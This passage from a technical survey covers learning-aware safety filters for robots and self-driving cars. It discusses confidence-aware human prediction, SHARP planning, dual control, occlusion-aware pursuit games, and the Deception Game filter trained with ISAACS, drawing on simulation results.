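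The filter has no formal guarantee because the network only approximates V. The method also treats p as measured rather than uncertain. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets* includes a case where p is the confidence β from the drone experiment, and *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) develops this combination for driving.

### How fast the estimate can change

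The opposite choice is to let the estimate move. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* gives it a rule of motion of its own:

new estimate = f(old estimate, person's position, person's action)

For a belief, f is Bayes' rule. The person's position and the robot's estimate form one system, and the person's actions drive it. Standard reachability methods can then compute how long the estimate takes to reach a chosen level of certainty. This time is shortest if the person tries to help and longest if they try to conceal their goal.

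In the driving simulations mentioned earlier, the longest time determined when the robot's plan branched. By then, the robot had to be 90% sure whether the other car would turn left or go straight. The adversary could use only actions that a driver with its true goal would take with a probability of at least 27%. Without this limit, it could give up on the goal altogether.

When the robot started with even odds on the two manoeuvres and split its plan at the computed time, the smallest gap between the cars averaged 0.55 metres, and the robot got to within 3.4 metres of its goal. Guarding against both manoeuvres throughout widened the gap to 0.73 metres but left the robot 6.9 metres from its goal. When the robot used a rule of thumb that split the plan after a third of a second, the cars overlapped by 0.76 metres on average. The gap for the computed time had a standard deviation of 0.77 metres,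 so some of those runs may have had collisions.

The shortest time matters for confidence-aware prediction because it limits how soon the robot can notice that its model is wrong. The paper computes this time for a simulated bookshop where a person walks at 0.6 metres per second and β is either 0 or 1, with equal prior probability. Even when the person moves in the most revealing way, the robot needs 0.9 to 2.7 seconds to become 90% sure that the model has failed, and in 2.7 seconds the person walks 1.6 metres. The delay is longest in cramped corners, where every free path could be the start of a walk to the door.

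A single sidestep was enough evidence for the drone because the values of β were different. With β at 1, the model in that example would give a sidestep a probability of about 20%, against 25% for random movement, so each sidestep would be weak evidence and it would take ten of them to go from even odds to 90%. A designer who wants quick detection has to start with a model that makes sharp predictions.

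Recent work in this line has aimed to make prediction faster. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration to shorten the time between an observation and the new prediction, which helps when a robot has to replan many times a second. It can't shorten the 2.7 seconds in the bookshop corner, because faster inference doesn't supply the missing evidence.

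*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* treats the robot purely as an observer. The robot's actions don't appear in the equations, so the result is a length of time rather than a safe action. A filter has to include the robot's actions and its changing belief in the same game, as Hu and colleagues later did in *Deception Game*.

### Planning so that the filter rarely has to act

The other remedy is to plan around the filter, because overrides disrupt the task. The fallback policy brakes or swerves as hard as safety requires, regardless of comfort or lost time. A task policy that plans as if the filter weren't there will keep triggering these overrides.

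Suppose a car can either overtake another car, whose driver may be distracted, or hang back. Overtaking carries a penalty for time and discomfort of 10 if it goes smoothly, and 100 if the other car drifts over and the filter has to brake hard. Hanging back carries a penalty of 20. A planner that leaves overrides out of its predictions assigns overtaking a penalty of 10, so the car overtakes. If the chance of drifting is 15%, the true expected penalty for overtaking is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 23.5, so the car should hang back.

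*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) presents a planner that does this calculation. The name stands for shielding-aware robust planning, where shielding means safety filtering. The system uses a static filter that guards against anything the human driver could do, and the planner runs a copy of that filter inside its predictions. Wherever a planned action would fail the filter's check, the prediction uses the fallback action and its cost instead.

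To predict overrides, the planner must also predict the other driver, which it does with a scenario tree. Each node holds a possible future state of both cars and the belief the robot would have by then. The branches are different actions the driver might take, and the planner updates the belief along each one by Bayes' rule. The plan must use the same action in all scenarios that share a node, because the robot won't yet have the information to tell them apart.

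A full tree would be far too large. With four hypotheses about the driver and three possible actions, every node has 12 branches, and ten steps produce 62 billion scenarios. SHARP keeps at most 70 nodes. It follows one likely future for many steps, then adds branches that start early and lead to futures as different as possible from those already in the tree. Other planners of this kind add the most probable branches first, but a tree made only of probable futures would miss most overrides, because they usually follow from something improbable.

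SHARP therefore has a learning-aware planner on top of a static filter. A mistake in the planner's tree can reduce efficiency but not safety, because the filter still checks the action the car actually takes.

Hu and colleagues compared SHARP with a scenario-tree planner that had no safety terms, and with a version of that planner with a tuned penalty for coming near the other car. All three used the same filter and the same method to infer the other driver's intention. The team simulated 50 runs of an overtaking task and 50 of a traffic junction, with human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. On average, SHARP reduced the cost by at least 16% compared with the state of the art, and in the overtaking task it also triggered the filter less often than the planner with the penalty. Solving for a plan took 60 milliseconds on a laptop, well within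 the 0.2 seconds between decisions.

SHARP treats the human driver as someone who doesn't react to the robot. In 50 further runs, a simulated driver did react, and SHARP still outperformed the methods it was compared with. The robot just lost some confidence in its model, as the drone did at the coffee spill.

*DualShield* (2026) uses the same reachability value function in both the planner and the filter. The planner proposes many different manoeuvres with a generative model, and the value function steers these proposals towards safe ones. The filter then uses the value function to override any action that is still unsafe. In simulated driving, *DualShield* completed more of its tasks than the comparison methods could easily complete safely, but it depends on value functions computed in advance.

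### Acting in order to learn

SHARP's robot never acts to find out what the other driver wants, because its model assumes that the driver pays no attention to the robot. Under this assumption, nothing the robot does can change what the driver will reveal.

Real drivers react to other cars, and a robot can learn from their reactions. A driver who falls back when another car edges closer has shown that they are willing to let it in. In the overtaking example, suppose that edging closer adds 3 to the cost and reveals for certain whether overtaking will go smoothly. The car then overtakes in 85% of cases and hangs back in the rest, for an expected cost of 3 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 14.5, compared with 20 for hanging back straight away.

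This is dual control, in which the controller also considers what it will learn from an action. The idea dates back to Feldbaum's work in 1960. Learning and progress towards the goal can conflict, because the most informative action is seldom the most efficient one. "Explicit" methods add a reward for information to the planner's objective, and the designer has to choose its size. "Implicit" methods need no such reward, because they optimise the cost over a look-ahead in which the belief changes in response to the robot's actions. The plan then includes a probe whenever probing lowers the total cost, as it did in the calculation above.

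*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) combines implicit dual control with SHARP. The driver model now includes reactions to the robot, so the planner's tree contains both the probing actions and what the robot would learn from them. Probing also makes an override more likely because it brings the car closer to the other car. The planner therefore needs to account for both this risk and the information gained.

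They tried it on cars at one-tenth scale. The other car was a cooperative one, programmed to make way once the robot came close enough, but the robot didn't know this. Each of four planners had one trial from roughly the same starting distance:

- A planner with no filter could not guarantee that it would avoid a collision.
- A planner that anticipated overrides but didn't probe was too cautious and never completed the overtaking.
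- A planner that probed without anticipating overrides overtook aggressively and set off emergency interventions after near misses.
- The combined planner overtook without either problem.

The second trial is more informative because it shows that anticipating overrides can make a car overly cautious if nothing prompts it to reduce its uncertainty. But each planner was run only once, and the other car was programmed to reward exactly the probing that the method adds. The same probe would have a worse result against a driver who speeds up when crowded.

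However well it plans, the task policy can only choose better among the actions a static filter allows; it can't add to them. On the two-sided road, the filter stops the car at the entrance, but the camera gets its reading only after the car has gone in. The car has no override to plan around and no permitted action that would give it information, so SHARP and dual control would both leave it at the entrance.

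## Hidden road users: safety when part of the scene cannot be seen

On the two-sided road, the car could see the person, but drivers often don't know whether anyone is there. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reported to US regulators. In October 2023, one of its cars collided with a passenger car that had been behind a city bus at a San Francisco intersection. In February 2024, another struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. In April 2024, a third collided in Phoenix with a car that was turning left across its path, hidden by an SUV. The injuries were minor, and the reports assign no blame.

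Engineers call a blind spot of this kind an occlusion. The filter's information state is then a set of possible road users.

### A blind spot that never shrinks

The usual cautious method assumes that a vehicle may come out of the blind spot at any moment and at the highest speed allowed. It computes the forward reachable set, which is everywhere that vehicle could be at each future moment, and accepts a plan only if the plan avoids the whole set.

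This set grows quickly. At 15 metres per second, a hidden car could be 45 metres out of the blind spot after three seconds, so the filter treats all 45 metres as possibly occupied at the end of a three-second plan, even if the car using the filter can see that they are empty now. That car will observe the road many more times during those three seconds and could rule out some of the possibilities each time, but a static look-ahead ignores these future observations.

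A stopping-distance calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a car is approaching the top of a hill, and another car may be stopped just beyond the visible road. The approaching car brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, as in a simulation by Nyberg and colleagues, and it plans five seconds ahead.

If the look-ahead assumes that the standing car stays invisible until impact, the plan can't include braking for it. The moving car therefore has to stay within the road already in view for the whole plan. With 15 metres in view and a 5-second plan, it can average only 15 / 5 = 3 metres per second.

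If the look-ahead assumes that the car will see the obstacle as soon as it comes into view, the plan can continue past the visible road. The car only has to be able to stop within the distance it can see at each moment:

0.2v + v² / (2 × 5) ≤ 15

The highest speed that satisfies this is about 11.3 metres per second, nearly four times as fast.

| Road in view | Average speed if never seen until impact | Top speed if seen on leaving the occlusion |
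|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 3 m/s | 11.3 m/s |
| 30 m | 6 m/s | 16.3 m/s |
| 50 m | 10 m/s | 21.4 m/s |

On a hill, a filter can allow the higher speed even with a static look-ahead. It checks only whether the car could stop within the stretch of road now visible, and stopping there is safe whatever is over the top.

Nyberg and colleagues simulated this kind of filter on a car whose view shrank from 50 metres to 15 as it neared the crest of a hill. Without the filter, the car kept its speed and could not stop in time for a stationary car on the other side. The filter did not intervene for the first two seconds, then braked hard whether or not a stationary car was there. When the road was empty, the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again.

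Their own planner predicts how far the car will see at each point of a plan and keeps only plans that leave room to stop. It slowed the car in advance, so the filter did not need to intervene. This applies SHARP's remedy, planning around the filter, to blind spots. It works here because the filter already permits every speed from which the car can stop.

Overtaking a truck is harder. Stopping in the oncoming lane isn't safe, so the car has no single fallback that works for every vehicle the truck may be hiding. The right fallback depends on what the car sees after it pulls out, as on the two-sided road.

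### A game against a driver who may not exist

Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, treat the possible hidden vehicle as the pursuer in a pursuit game. The pursuer can start anywhere in the blind spot and tries to cause a collision. It sees everything, but the car sees only itself and the visible road until the pursuer comes into view. After that, each can see the other and react.

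The game therefore has two phases, which Zhang and Fisac solve in reverse order. In the second phase, the pursuer is visible and the Isaacs equation applies as usual. For each state of the car, the solution gives a *danger zone*, D, the set of pursuer states from which the car can no longer be sure of escaping. The car will know which pursuer it is facing, so it can brake for one and accelerate past another rather than find one manoeuvre that works against them all.

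In the first phase, the car has nothing to react to, so it follows a plan. For that plan, Zhang and Fisac compute the *forward hidden set*, H(t). It contains every state the pursuer could have reached by time t without coming into view along the way or hitting an obstacle. To win, the pursuer has to enter the danger zone before the car sees it. A plan that avoids the known obstacles is therefore safe exactly when

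H(t) ∩ D(t) = ∅ for every t

In words, any vehicle that could still be hidden at time t is far enough away to be avoided if it appears. The condition therefore requires the pursuer to become visible before it reaches the danger zone, and guarantees that some escape is still available when it does become visible.

Instead of H, the static method uses the set of all places the pursuer could reach, including places where the car would have seen it. It also requires that the plan itself never intersect that set, so it doesn't account for the car's ability to change course.

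This filter never has to rely on a probability, unlike the filter with a discard threshold on the two-sided road. If the sensors miss nothing within their field of view, a clear view of an empty stretch of road rules out a car there completely. Inferring another driver's intention rarely gives such a definite answer.

The guarantee also requires the hidden vehicle to keep to the assumed limits on speed and acceleration. The game covers only one hidden opponent at a time, so the car must avoid the full forward reachable set of any others. At a junction with several blind corners, this would bring back much of the caution that the game otherwise avoids.

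### Why the car edges out

The safety condition and the goal of making progress are enough to make the car edge out, without a separate reward for looking. Moving sideways from behind a truck improves the view, which removes states from H. Moving slowly lets the car drop back if needed, which keeps D small. A planner that looks far enough ahead finds that the car can get past the truck by starting slowly and getting a better view, but not by staying behind it. This is implicit dual control, with a worst-case safety condition in place of an average cost.

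Suppose the car needs six seconds in the oncoming lane to pass a truck, at an average of 16 metres per second, and oncoming traffic may travel at 20 metres per second. The car and an oncoming vehicle would then approach each other at 36 metres per second, so a car that had to commit to the whole manoeuvre in advance would need 6 × 36 = 216 metres of clear road.

Soon after pulling out, the car can still get back behind the truck in two seconds. At 12 metres per second, it needs only 2 × (12 + 20) = 64 metres of clear road to try overtaking. Later, it can no longer drop back and has to finish. If that takes three more seconds, it needs to see 3 × 36 = 108 metres of clear road, but by then the truck no longer blocks its view.

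The car repeats the check before every step, using its latest view. The planner assumes that nobody will appear and picks the fastest plan, while the condition ensures that the car can respond safely if somebody does. If a step fails the check, the car follows the escape until it is back in a state known to be safe, such as standing in its own lane. A wrong prediction of the future view can cause an unnecessary escape, but it can't remove the guarantee, because the car checks each step against what it actually sees.

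Computing the danger zone exactly is too slow for a moving car, so the prototype considers only a short list of escape manoeuvres. Considering fewer manoeuvres makes the computed danger zone larger than the real one, so the filter is somewhat too cautious but still safe.

### Three simulated drives

Zhang and Fisac tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, against a baseline that avoided the full forward reachable set.

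On a blind hill, the car started at 30 metres per second and planned five seconds ahead. It crossed the hill faster than the baseline did.

At a T-junction, parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. The car slowed as it approached until its view improved. In one run, it detected another vehicle just before the last point where it could still stop. That vehicle was outside the danger zone, so the car accelerated through. In another run, a vehicle came into view earlier and would have entered the danger zone if the car had gone ahead. The car stopped, waited for the vehicle to leave the junction and then moved off slowly. The baseline froze at the junction every time, because its predicted blind spot kept spreading over the road throughout its three-second plan.

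In the third test, the car had to overtake a truck. It started 10 metres behind the truck, with both travelling at 12 metres per second. The car first dropped back to get a better view past the truck, and then changed lanes. It held a steady speed until it could see enough road to finish overtaking, and then accelerated and merged in front. When the oncoming vehicle appeared earlier, the car braked and moved back behind the truck. The baseline stayed in its lane throughout the test.

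These are single runs with staged traffic, and Zhang and Fisac do not report collision rates. The simulator supplied the exact state of every visible vehicle. The runs show that the static assumption can block a manoeuvre altogether, but the evidence for safety comes from the theorem.

### Using what the car has already seen

The hidden set also shrinks if the filter keeps earlier views. A space behind a parked van may be large enough to hide a car. But if a car could have got there only by crossing road that was visibly empty a second ago, the filter can rule out a car there.

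Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, measure how much remembering earlier views helps. They sample possible hidden vehicles and pedestrians, trace each one backwards in time, and keep only those with at least one possible past that the recorded views don't contradict. In eight scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, extending the memory from one frame to twenty removed about 18% of the candidates on average, leaving most of them for future views to confirm or rule out.

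They then search for the hidden vehicle that would cause the most trouble even after the car has responded:

min over hidden trajectories of (max over the car's responses of the driving score)

In six scenes, the search found hidden vehicles that would have hit the car on its original plan but that the car could have avoided by responding. In the other two, it found no vehicle that could legally cause a collision. The method can't certify a driving system, only test it, because it samples a finite number of candidates and could miss the worst one. The formula also picks a separate response for each hidden trajectory. A real car can't do that until the hidden vehicle appears, so the test is realistic only if the responses start no earlier than the moment it appears.

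Memory also matters for road users that were visible and then became hidden. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) describes a learned driving system that keeps track of them. In one example, a system without this memory stopped tracking a vehicle as soon as another vehicle hid it, and planned a path that crossed the one the hidden vehicle was about to take. The memory can't help with a road user the car has never seen.

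### Putting a probability on the blind spot

A worst-case filter may have no safe way forward on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, because a pedestrian could step out from behind any of them. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the probability of staying safe to be at least 1 − ε, where the designer chooses ε.

They estimate this probability, Ψ, by simulating many drives from the car's current position and speed. In each simulation, the car drives normally until a pedestrian comes into view and then brakes hard. The estimate is the share of drives without a collision, so it accounts for the car's ability to react to what it will see.

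The controller may then choose only actions for which

rate of change of Ψ ≥ −η × (Ψ − (1 − ε))

where η is a number between 0 and 1. Take ε = 0.01 and η = 0.5. If Ψ is 0.996, it may fall by at most 0.003 per second. If it has dropped to 0.98, the car must choose an action that raises it by at least 0.005 per second. Wang and colleagues prove that a car that starts above the required probability and always meets this condition stays above it. The result depends on the model of where pedestrians are and how they walk, which a worst-case filter doesn't need.

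In *Is Anyone There?*, Packer, Rhinehart and colleagues (2023) learn such a model from recorded driving. Their neural network predicts how the vehicles in a scene will move, including some the robot hasn't seen yet. It also predicts whether the robot will detect each one, which depends on where the robot goes. A planner that uses the network can therefore predict that inching into a junction will improve the view. According to the project page, *Active Visual Planning*, the recordings may be incomplete, with cars passing in and out of sight.

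Packer and colleagues tested their planner in the CARLA simulator in scenes with a truck to overtake, a blind hill or an intersection, the same kinds of scene that Zhang and Fisac used. They report that it drove optimally, while methods that ignored unseen vehicles were either overconfident or too timid. But the same scenarios supplied the training data, with a fixed list of outcomes at set frequencies, and the planner learned from those frequencies how often a hidden car appears. If hidden cars are more common or faster on a real road, the method does not limit the risk. Zhang and Fisac's car would still be safe if every blind spot held a car, as long as those cars kept to the assumed limits on speed and acceleration.

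*Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception*, a 2024 paper, describes another learned driver, which slows down to probe when a truck blocks its view. Depending on the setting, it was 37% to 61% more efficient in speed than a more cautious method based on reachable sets. It also had far fewer collisions than a planner that ignored blind spots.

Some planners assume a time when the hidden vehicle will appear. The game in *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations* (2023) sets a fixed branching time, as RACP does for intentions, and assumes that any hidden agent will be visible after that. If the truck still blocks the view at that time, the robot's plan relies on information it doesn't have. Zhang and Fisac's condition avoids this problem because it derives the time of detection from the car's path and field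 of view.

### Unmapped space and moving obstacles

A robot in a building it has never visited must also work out what is safe as new space comes into view. Re-solving the value equation for every new view takes too long. In the doctoral dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks in advance to produce the safety function from the robot's current observations.

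The networks learn only part of the function. The value V can never exceed the current safety margin g, so

V = g − correction, with correction ≥ 0

In the braking car example, g is the gap to the obstacle and the correction is the stopping distance. The robot computes g directly, and the network supplies the correction. Even a wrong correction can't make V positive inside an obstacle that g represents. But it can make V too high near the obstacle, where the robot has not hit anything but can no longer stop.

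The version of the filter that works from the robot's observation covers only static surroundings. A snapshot of a room is enough to tell how close a robot can safely get to a wall, but not to a person, because that depends on how fast the person is moving and where they may go next. For moving obstacles, Derajić therefore computes a separate safety function for each detected obstacle, based on its position and motion relative to the robot, and combines these functions. This handles any number of obstacles, but being safe from each one separately doesn't always mean being safe from all of them together, since a robot may be able to avoid either of two people and still be trapped between them.

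In simulations and in hardware tests on ground robots and drones, the learned functions avoided collisions better than geometric checks and hand-designed rules, particularly when obstacles moved. But a moving obstacle has no safety function until the robot detects it, so blind spots, such as a doorway with a person hidden behind the door, need separate treatment.

### Choosing which sensor to read

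A robot can also reduce its uncertainty without moving, by choosing which sensor to read. In *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Udupa and Fu (2026) study a monitor that must predict whether a robot will enter a failure state within the next k steps while reading at most one sensor at a time.

Let p be the probability of failure that the monitor has calculated from its readings so far. Its uncertainty is the Shannon entropy

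H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.1, and 0.08 when p is 0.01. The monitor learns a policy for choosing sensors that minimises the average entropy plus α times a penalty for the readings. The entropy measures uncertainty only about the safety prediction, so if a robot could be in either of two empty corridors, a sensor that tells them apart does not reduce the entropy.

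In the simulation, a robot carries a chemical through a network of 45 locations where other traffic moves at random. Ten sensors each cover a few locations and miss what is there 15% of the time. Udupa and Fu compare the learned policy with random sensor choices and with an oracle that always knows the full current state. They score each with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for none). A lower score is better.

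| Steps ahead | Random choices | Learned choices | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

The learned policy closed 69% to 75% of the gap between random choices and the oracle, and spent less on readings than the random policy. The oracle's score also gets worse further ahead, because nobody can foresee random movements. At 15 steps, most of the learned policy's remaining error comes from these movements, so better sensing would not remove it.

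Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, and Udupa and Fu's monitor needs an accurate model of how the robot and the traffic move. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the robot is safe, since entropy is zero when the monitor gives a crash a probability of one. The monitor only makes predictions, so to prevent the crash, a filter would have to receive the prediction while the robot still had a safe action left. Zhang and Fisac build this deadline into their condition.

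## A driving filter that anticipates its own learning: the Deception Game

Zhang and Fisac's car can find out whether a hidden vehicle exists by getting a clear view of the road, but a car can't see what a person intends to do. It can only form a belief from how the person moves, and the person can move in ways that mislead it. Hu and colleagues, including Zhang and Fisac, designed a safety filter for this situation in *Deception Game*. In *From Gambits to Assurances*, Hu (2025) calls it the first safety filter for interactive robots whose analysis includes what the robot will learn.

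The main example in "Deception Game" is a car that can't tell whether the person crossing the road is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The car has to reach a point further down the road without hitting the person or leaving the road.

### Putting the belief into the state

The state in this example consists of eight numbers. The first seven make up the physical state x, with five describing the car's motion and two giving the person's position. The eighth is the belief b, which is the car's probability that the person is a pedestrian.

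The physical state changes as the car and the person move, and the belief changes by an update rule that Hu and colleagues call the learning dynamics. The rule in this example is Bayes' rule, but it can be any algorithm that turns observations into updated predictions. The observations may contain a bounded measurement error.

The filter can't determine in advance what the person will do, but it can compute how the car's belief would change after any given movement, because the update rule is part of the car's software. For each movement in the look-ahead, it therefore computes both the person's resulting position and the car's updated belief.

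Suppose the person might dart forward 4 metres in half a second, after which the car would need two seconds to pass behind them. A worst-case static look-ahead assumes the person could then turn round and come back at a pedestrian's 2 metres per second, closing the 4-metre gap just in time to block the car. A learning-aware look-ahead takes into account that the car would know from the dart that the person is riding a Segway, and Segway riders can't move backwards in this model. The gap would therefore stay open, so the car can plan to use it before the person has moved.

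### Which actions the filter guards against

Each type comes with a known set of possible actions, here the speed ranges given earlier for a pedestrian and a Segway rider. The filter combines the sets of all types that are still likely enough:

A(x, b) = all actions possible for any type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

Hu and colleagues call this the inferred control bound. The designer chooses the threshold ε. With a threshold of 0.2, it works as follows.

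| Probability of pedestrian | Types the filter keeps | Movements it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both | 8 m/s forwards to 2 m/s backwards |
| 0.9 | Pedestrian | 2 m/s forwards to 2 m/s backwards |
| 0.1 | Segway rider | 8 m/s forwards to standing still |

Beliefs of 0.21 and 0.79 produce the same set of actions because both types are above the threshold either way. The belief affects the present step only by determining which types are kept. It also affects later steps, because at 0.79 one or two more observations could drop the Segway rider below the threshold.

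If the threshold is zero, every type passes it whatever its probability, so the set of actions no longer depends on the belief. The filter becomes the ordinary worst-case filter.

If the threshold is too high, the filter can be left with nothing to guard against. With two types, a belief of 0.5 in each and a threshold of 0.6, the filter would discard both. With nine possible destinations, an even belief gives each about 0.11, so the filter would discard them all at a threshold of 0.2. The larger version of the example uses a threshold of 0.2 for the person's type and 0.05 for their destination.

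Hu and colleagues describe the threshold as a measure of the designer's confidence in the car's inference. They suggest setting it by testing the inference on a large dataset or by having the component that supplies the predictions guarantee a value. They list the need to choose it carefully as a limitation of the method.

### The inference hypothesis

As on the two-sided road, the filter relies on the inference hypothesis: at every moment, the car must assign a probability of at least the threshold ε to some type that could take the person's next action.

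This is a weaker requirement than identifying the person correctly. If the car mistakes a pedestrian for a Segway rider, the error does no harm while the pedestrian walks forwards at 1 metre per second, because a Segway rider could do the same. The hypothesis fails when the pedestrian turns back.

Hu and colleagues justify the assumption with the example of a highway. A car may start out assigning almost no probability to a person crossing. But before people cross, they usually walk up to the edge and turn towards the road, which the car can observe. By the time they step out, the car should no longer rate crossing as improbable. The argument is weaker for someone who runs out without warning, and weaker still for someone who wants to take the car by surprise.

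### How a discarded type returns

The contingency filter and the learning-aware filter both restore a discarded type once its probability reaches the threshold again, but only the learning-aware filter's look-ahead includes this possibility.

Suppose the car is 99.9% sure that the person is a Segway rider, so the pedestrian has a probability of 0.001. The person slows to a walking pace but keeps moving forwards. A Segway rider can do this too, so the inference hypothesis still holds. But suppose that each slow movement is nine times as likely from a pedestrian. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by nine each time:

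| Slow movements observed | Odds of pedestrian | Probability of pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.0090 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.081 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 42% |

With a threshold of 0.15, the pedestrian returns after the third movement, and from then on the person may also double back. A learning-aware filter accounts for this sequence in advance and keeps the car out of any position where the third slow movement would leave it without a safe response. A contingency filter starts to guard against doubling back only after the third movement, when it may be too late.

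Even from a starting probability of one in a million, a type needs only six such movements to return. It can never return from exactly zero, because multiplying zero by nine gives zero. A designer who uses Bayes' rule should therefore give every type some probability at the start.

### The value equation and its guarantee

The filter in *Deception Game* has to reach a target as well as avoid failure. It therefore adds a term ℓ(x) to the learning-aware value equation, which is positive or zero once the car has reached the target:

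V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over o in A(x, b) of V(x′, b′) } }

The inner "max" means the car succeeds if it is already at the target or has an action that leads there whatever the person does next. The full equation also takes the worst case over bounded disturbances to the motion and bounded errors in the observation.

If V(x, b) is zero or more, the car has a policy that will reach the target without a failure. This follows from standard reachability theory because the belief is part of the state. The guarantee holds against every sequence of actions that satisfies the inference hypothesis, including deliberately hostile ones. It requires correct models of the car, the person and the sensor errors, as well as the exact value function.

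### Why the car probes and the person deceives

Like the car edging out from behind a truck, this car may act to gain information even though it gets no separate reward for doing so. If an action makes the person reveal their type, the car has a smaller set of movements to guard against later, which can turn a negative value into a positive one.

The other player in the equation minimises the value, so it has the opposite incentive. A person who stays ambiguous keeps more actions available and can use them when the car is close.

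In the simplest version of the example, the likelihood of each type's movements follows a bell curve centred on the average of its permitted speeds, which is zero for the pedestrian and 4 metres per second forwards for the Segway rider. The curves have the same width, so moving forwards at exactly 2 metres per second is equally likely for both types, and the car's belief doesn't change however long it watches. A jogger moving at that speed would produce the same observations without trying to deceive anyone.

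With a threshold of 0.2, a deceptive person can keep the car's belief anywhere between 20% and 80% and still force it to guard against both types.

Hu and colleagues describe a simulated run in which both sides used these strategies. For the first 4.4 seconds, the person alternated between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider. The car then deliberately steered left. To stay in its way, the person had to move in the direction that no Segway rider in the model can go, which revealed that they were a pedestrian. The car could then rule out their coming back faster than 2 metres per second, so it turned right and passed in front of them.

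Steering left revealed the person's type because no movement would have let them both hide it and keep blocking the car.

### Training a policy against an adversary

The full version of the example has 18 variables, far too many to solve on a grid, so Hu and colleagues approximate the solution with neural networks trained with ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety).

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) developed the method in *ISAACS* for robots that face physical disturbances such as uneven ground or wind. It trains three networks together in a simulator. One controls the robot and is trained to keep it safe. Another controls the disturbance and is trained to cause a failure. The third, called the critic, estimates the safety value of each situation together with the actions the other two networks take in it.

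After each simulated step, the method compares the critic's estimate with a target based on the value equation and adjusts the critic to reduce the difference. It then adjusts the robot's policy towards actions with a higher estimated value, and the adversary's policy towards actions with a lower one. It updates the adversary more often than the robot. This matches the order in the equation, where the adversary responds to the robot's choice.

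A robot that practises against one opponent may learn to beat only that opponent. ISAACS therefore keeps a leaderboard of earlier adversaries and draws an opponent from it for each episode, favouring those that win most often.

The training uses a discounted version of the equation, with a factor γ just below 1. *MAGICS* (2024), a later method of the same kind, interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends at each step. The discount gives distant failures less weight. If γ stayed at 0.99, a collision 200 steps ahead would have only about 13% of its full weight. The discounted equation approaches the original only as γ approaches 1.

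In *Deception Game*, the adversary is the person crossing the road. At every simulated step, the car's learning algorithm produces a new belief, and both policies receive it along with the physical state. If the person's policy outputs an action outside A(x, b), the simulator replaces it with a permitted one, so the inference hypothesis holds throughout training. The method needs to run the learning algorithm but doesn't need equations for it, so a large neural predictor can be used in place of Bayes' rule.

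### How far a learned policy falls short

Hsu and colleagues checked their method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough that they could compute the correct answer on a grid of 91 million cells. The critic wrongly rated 1.4% of states as safe and 20.4% as unsafe, so most of its errors were cautious.

The learned controller was less reliable. Against the true worst-case disturbance, it failed from 10.4% of the states where the exact controller stayed safe. The learned adversary also missed 12% of the states where the learned controller could fail, so those states looked safe.

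For this reason, Hsu and colleagues check each action at runtime instead of relying on the networks alone. Their filter simulates the learned policy forward and computes every state the car could reach under any permitted disturbance. If none of those states is a failure, the filter allows the action. When it simulated 50 steps ahead, this check kept the car safe in all 395 tests for each of three training runs. Using only the sign of the critic's value kept the car safe in 94% of tests.

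The simulations in *Deception Game* use the same training but not this check. It would be hard to apply to the road crossing. Disturbances changed the race car's motion only slightly, but someone who may be on a Segway could travel 40 metres in five seconds. If the filter had to keep one planned path clear of everywhere that person could be, it would be as cautious as the filters that let a blind spot spread over the road.

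Hu reports that the two sides may also oscillate during training if the algorithm ignores how each responds to the other. *MAGICS* accounts for these responses and is proven to converge if training starts close enough to a solution. The proof covers only training, so the resulting policy can still be unsafe.

### Exact computation in five dimensions

Hu and colleagues tested their method in three simulated driving studies, all published in 2023, with no real cars or people. In these tests, the policy computed from the game drove the car. A safety filter would instead use that policy as a fallback and let a task policy drive most of the time.

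In the smallest study, the team simplified the car's motion and confined the person to a line across the road. This left four physical variables and one for the belief, so they could solve the equation on a grid. They compared the learning-aware policy with the three static variants described earlier, testing each in 1,000 random scenarios with a threshold of 0.2.

In one set of trials, the person kept to the inference hypothesis. In another, they could also take actions the car was ignoring, from types whose probability had fallen as low as 0.05.

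| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Worst case | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Learning-aware | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the hypothesis held, the learning-aware policy was as safe as the worst-case policy and took about 25% less time. It was 5% slower than the policy that planned only for the most likely type, which failed in one trial in nine. According to Hu and colleagues, the worst-case policy in this setting is equivalent to the best possible control barrier function, so a better-designed barrier filter that guarded against the same actions would not have removed that policy's delay.

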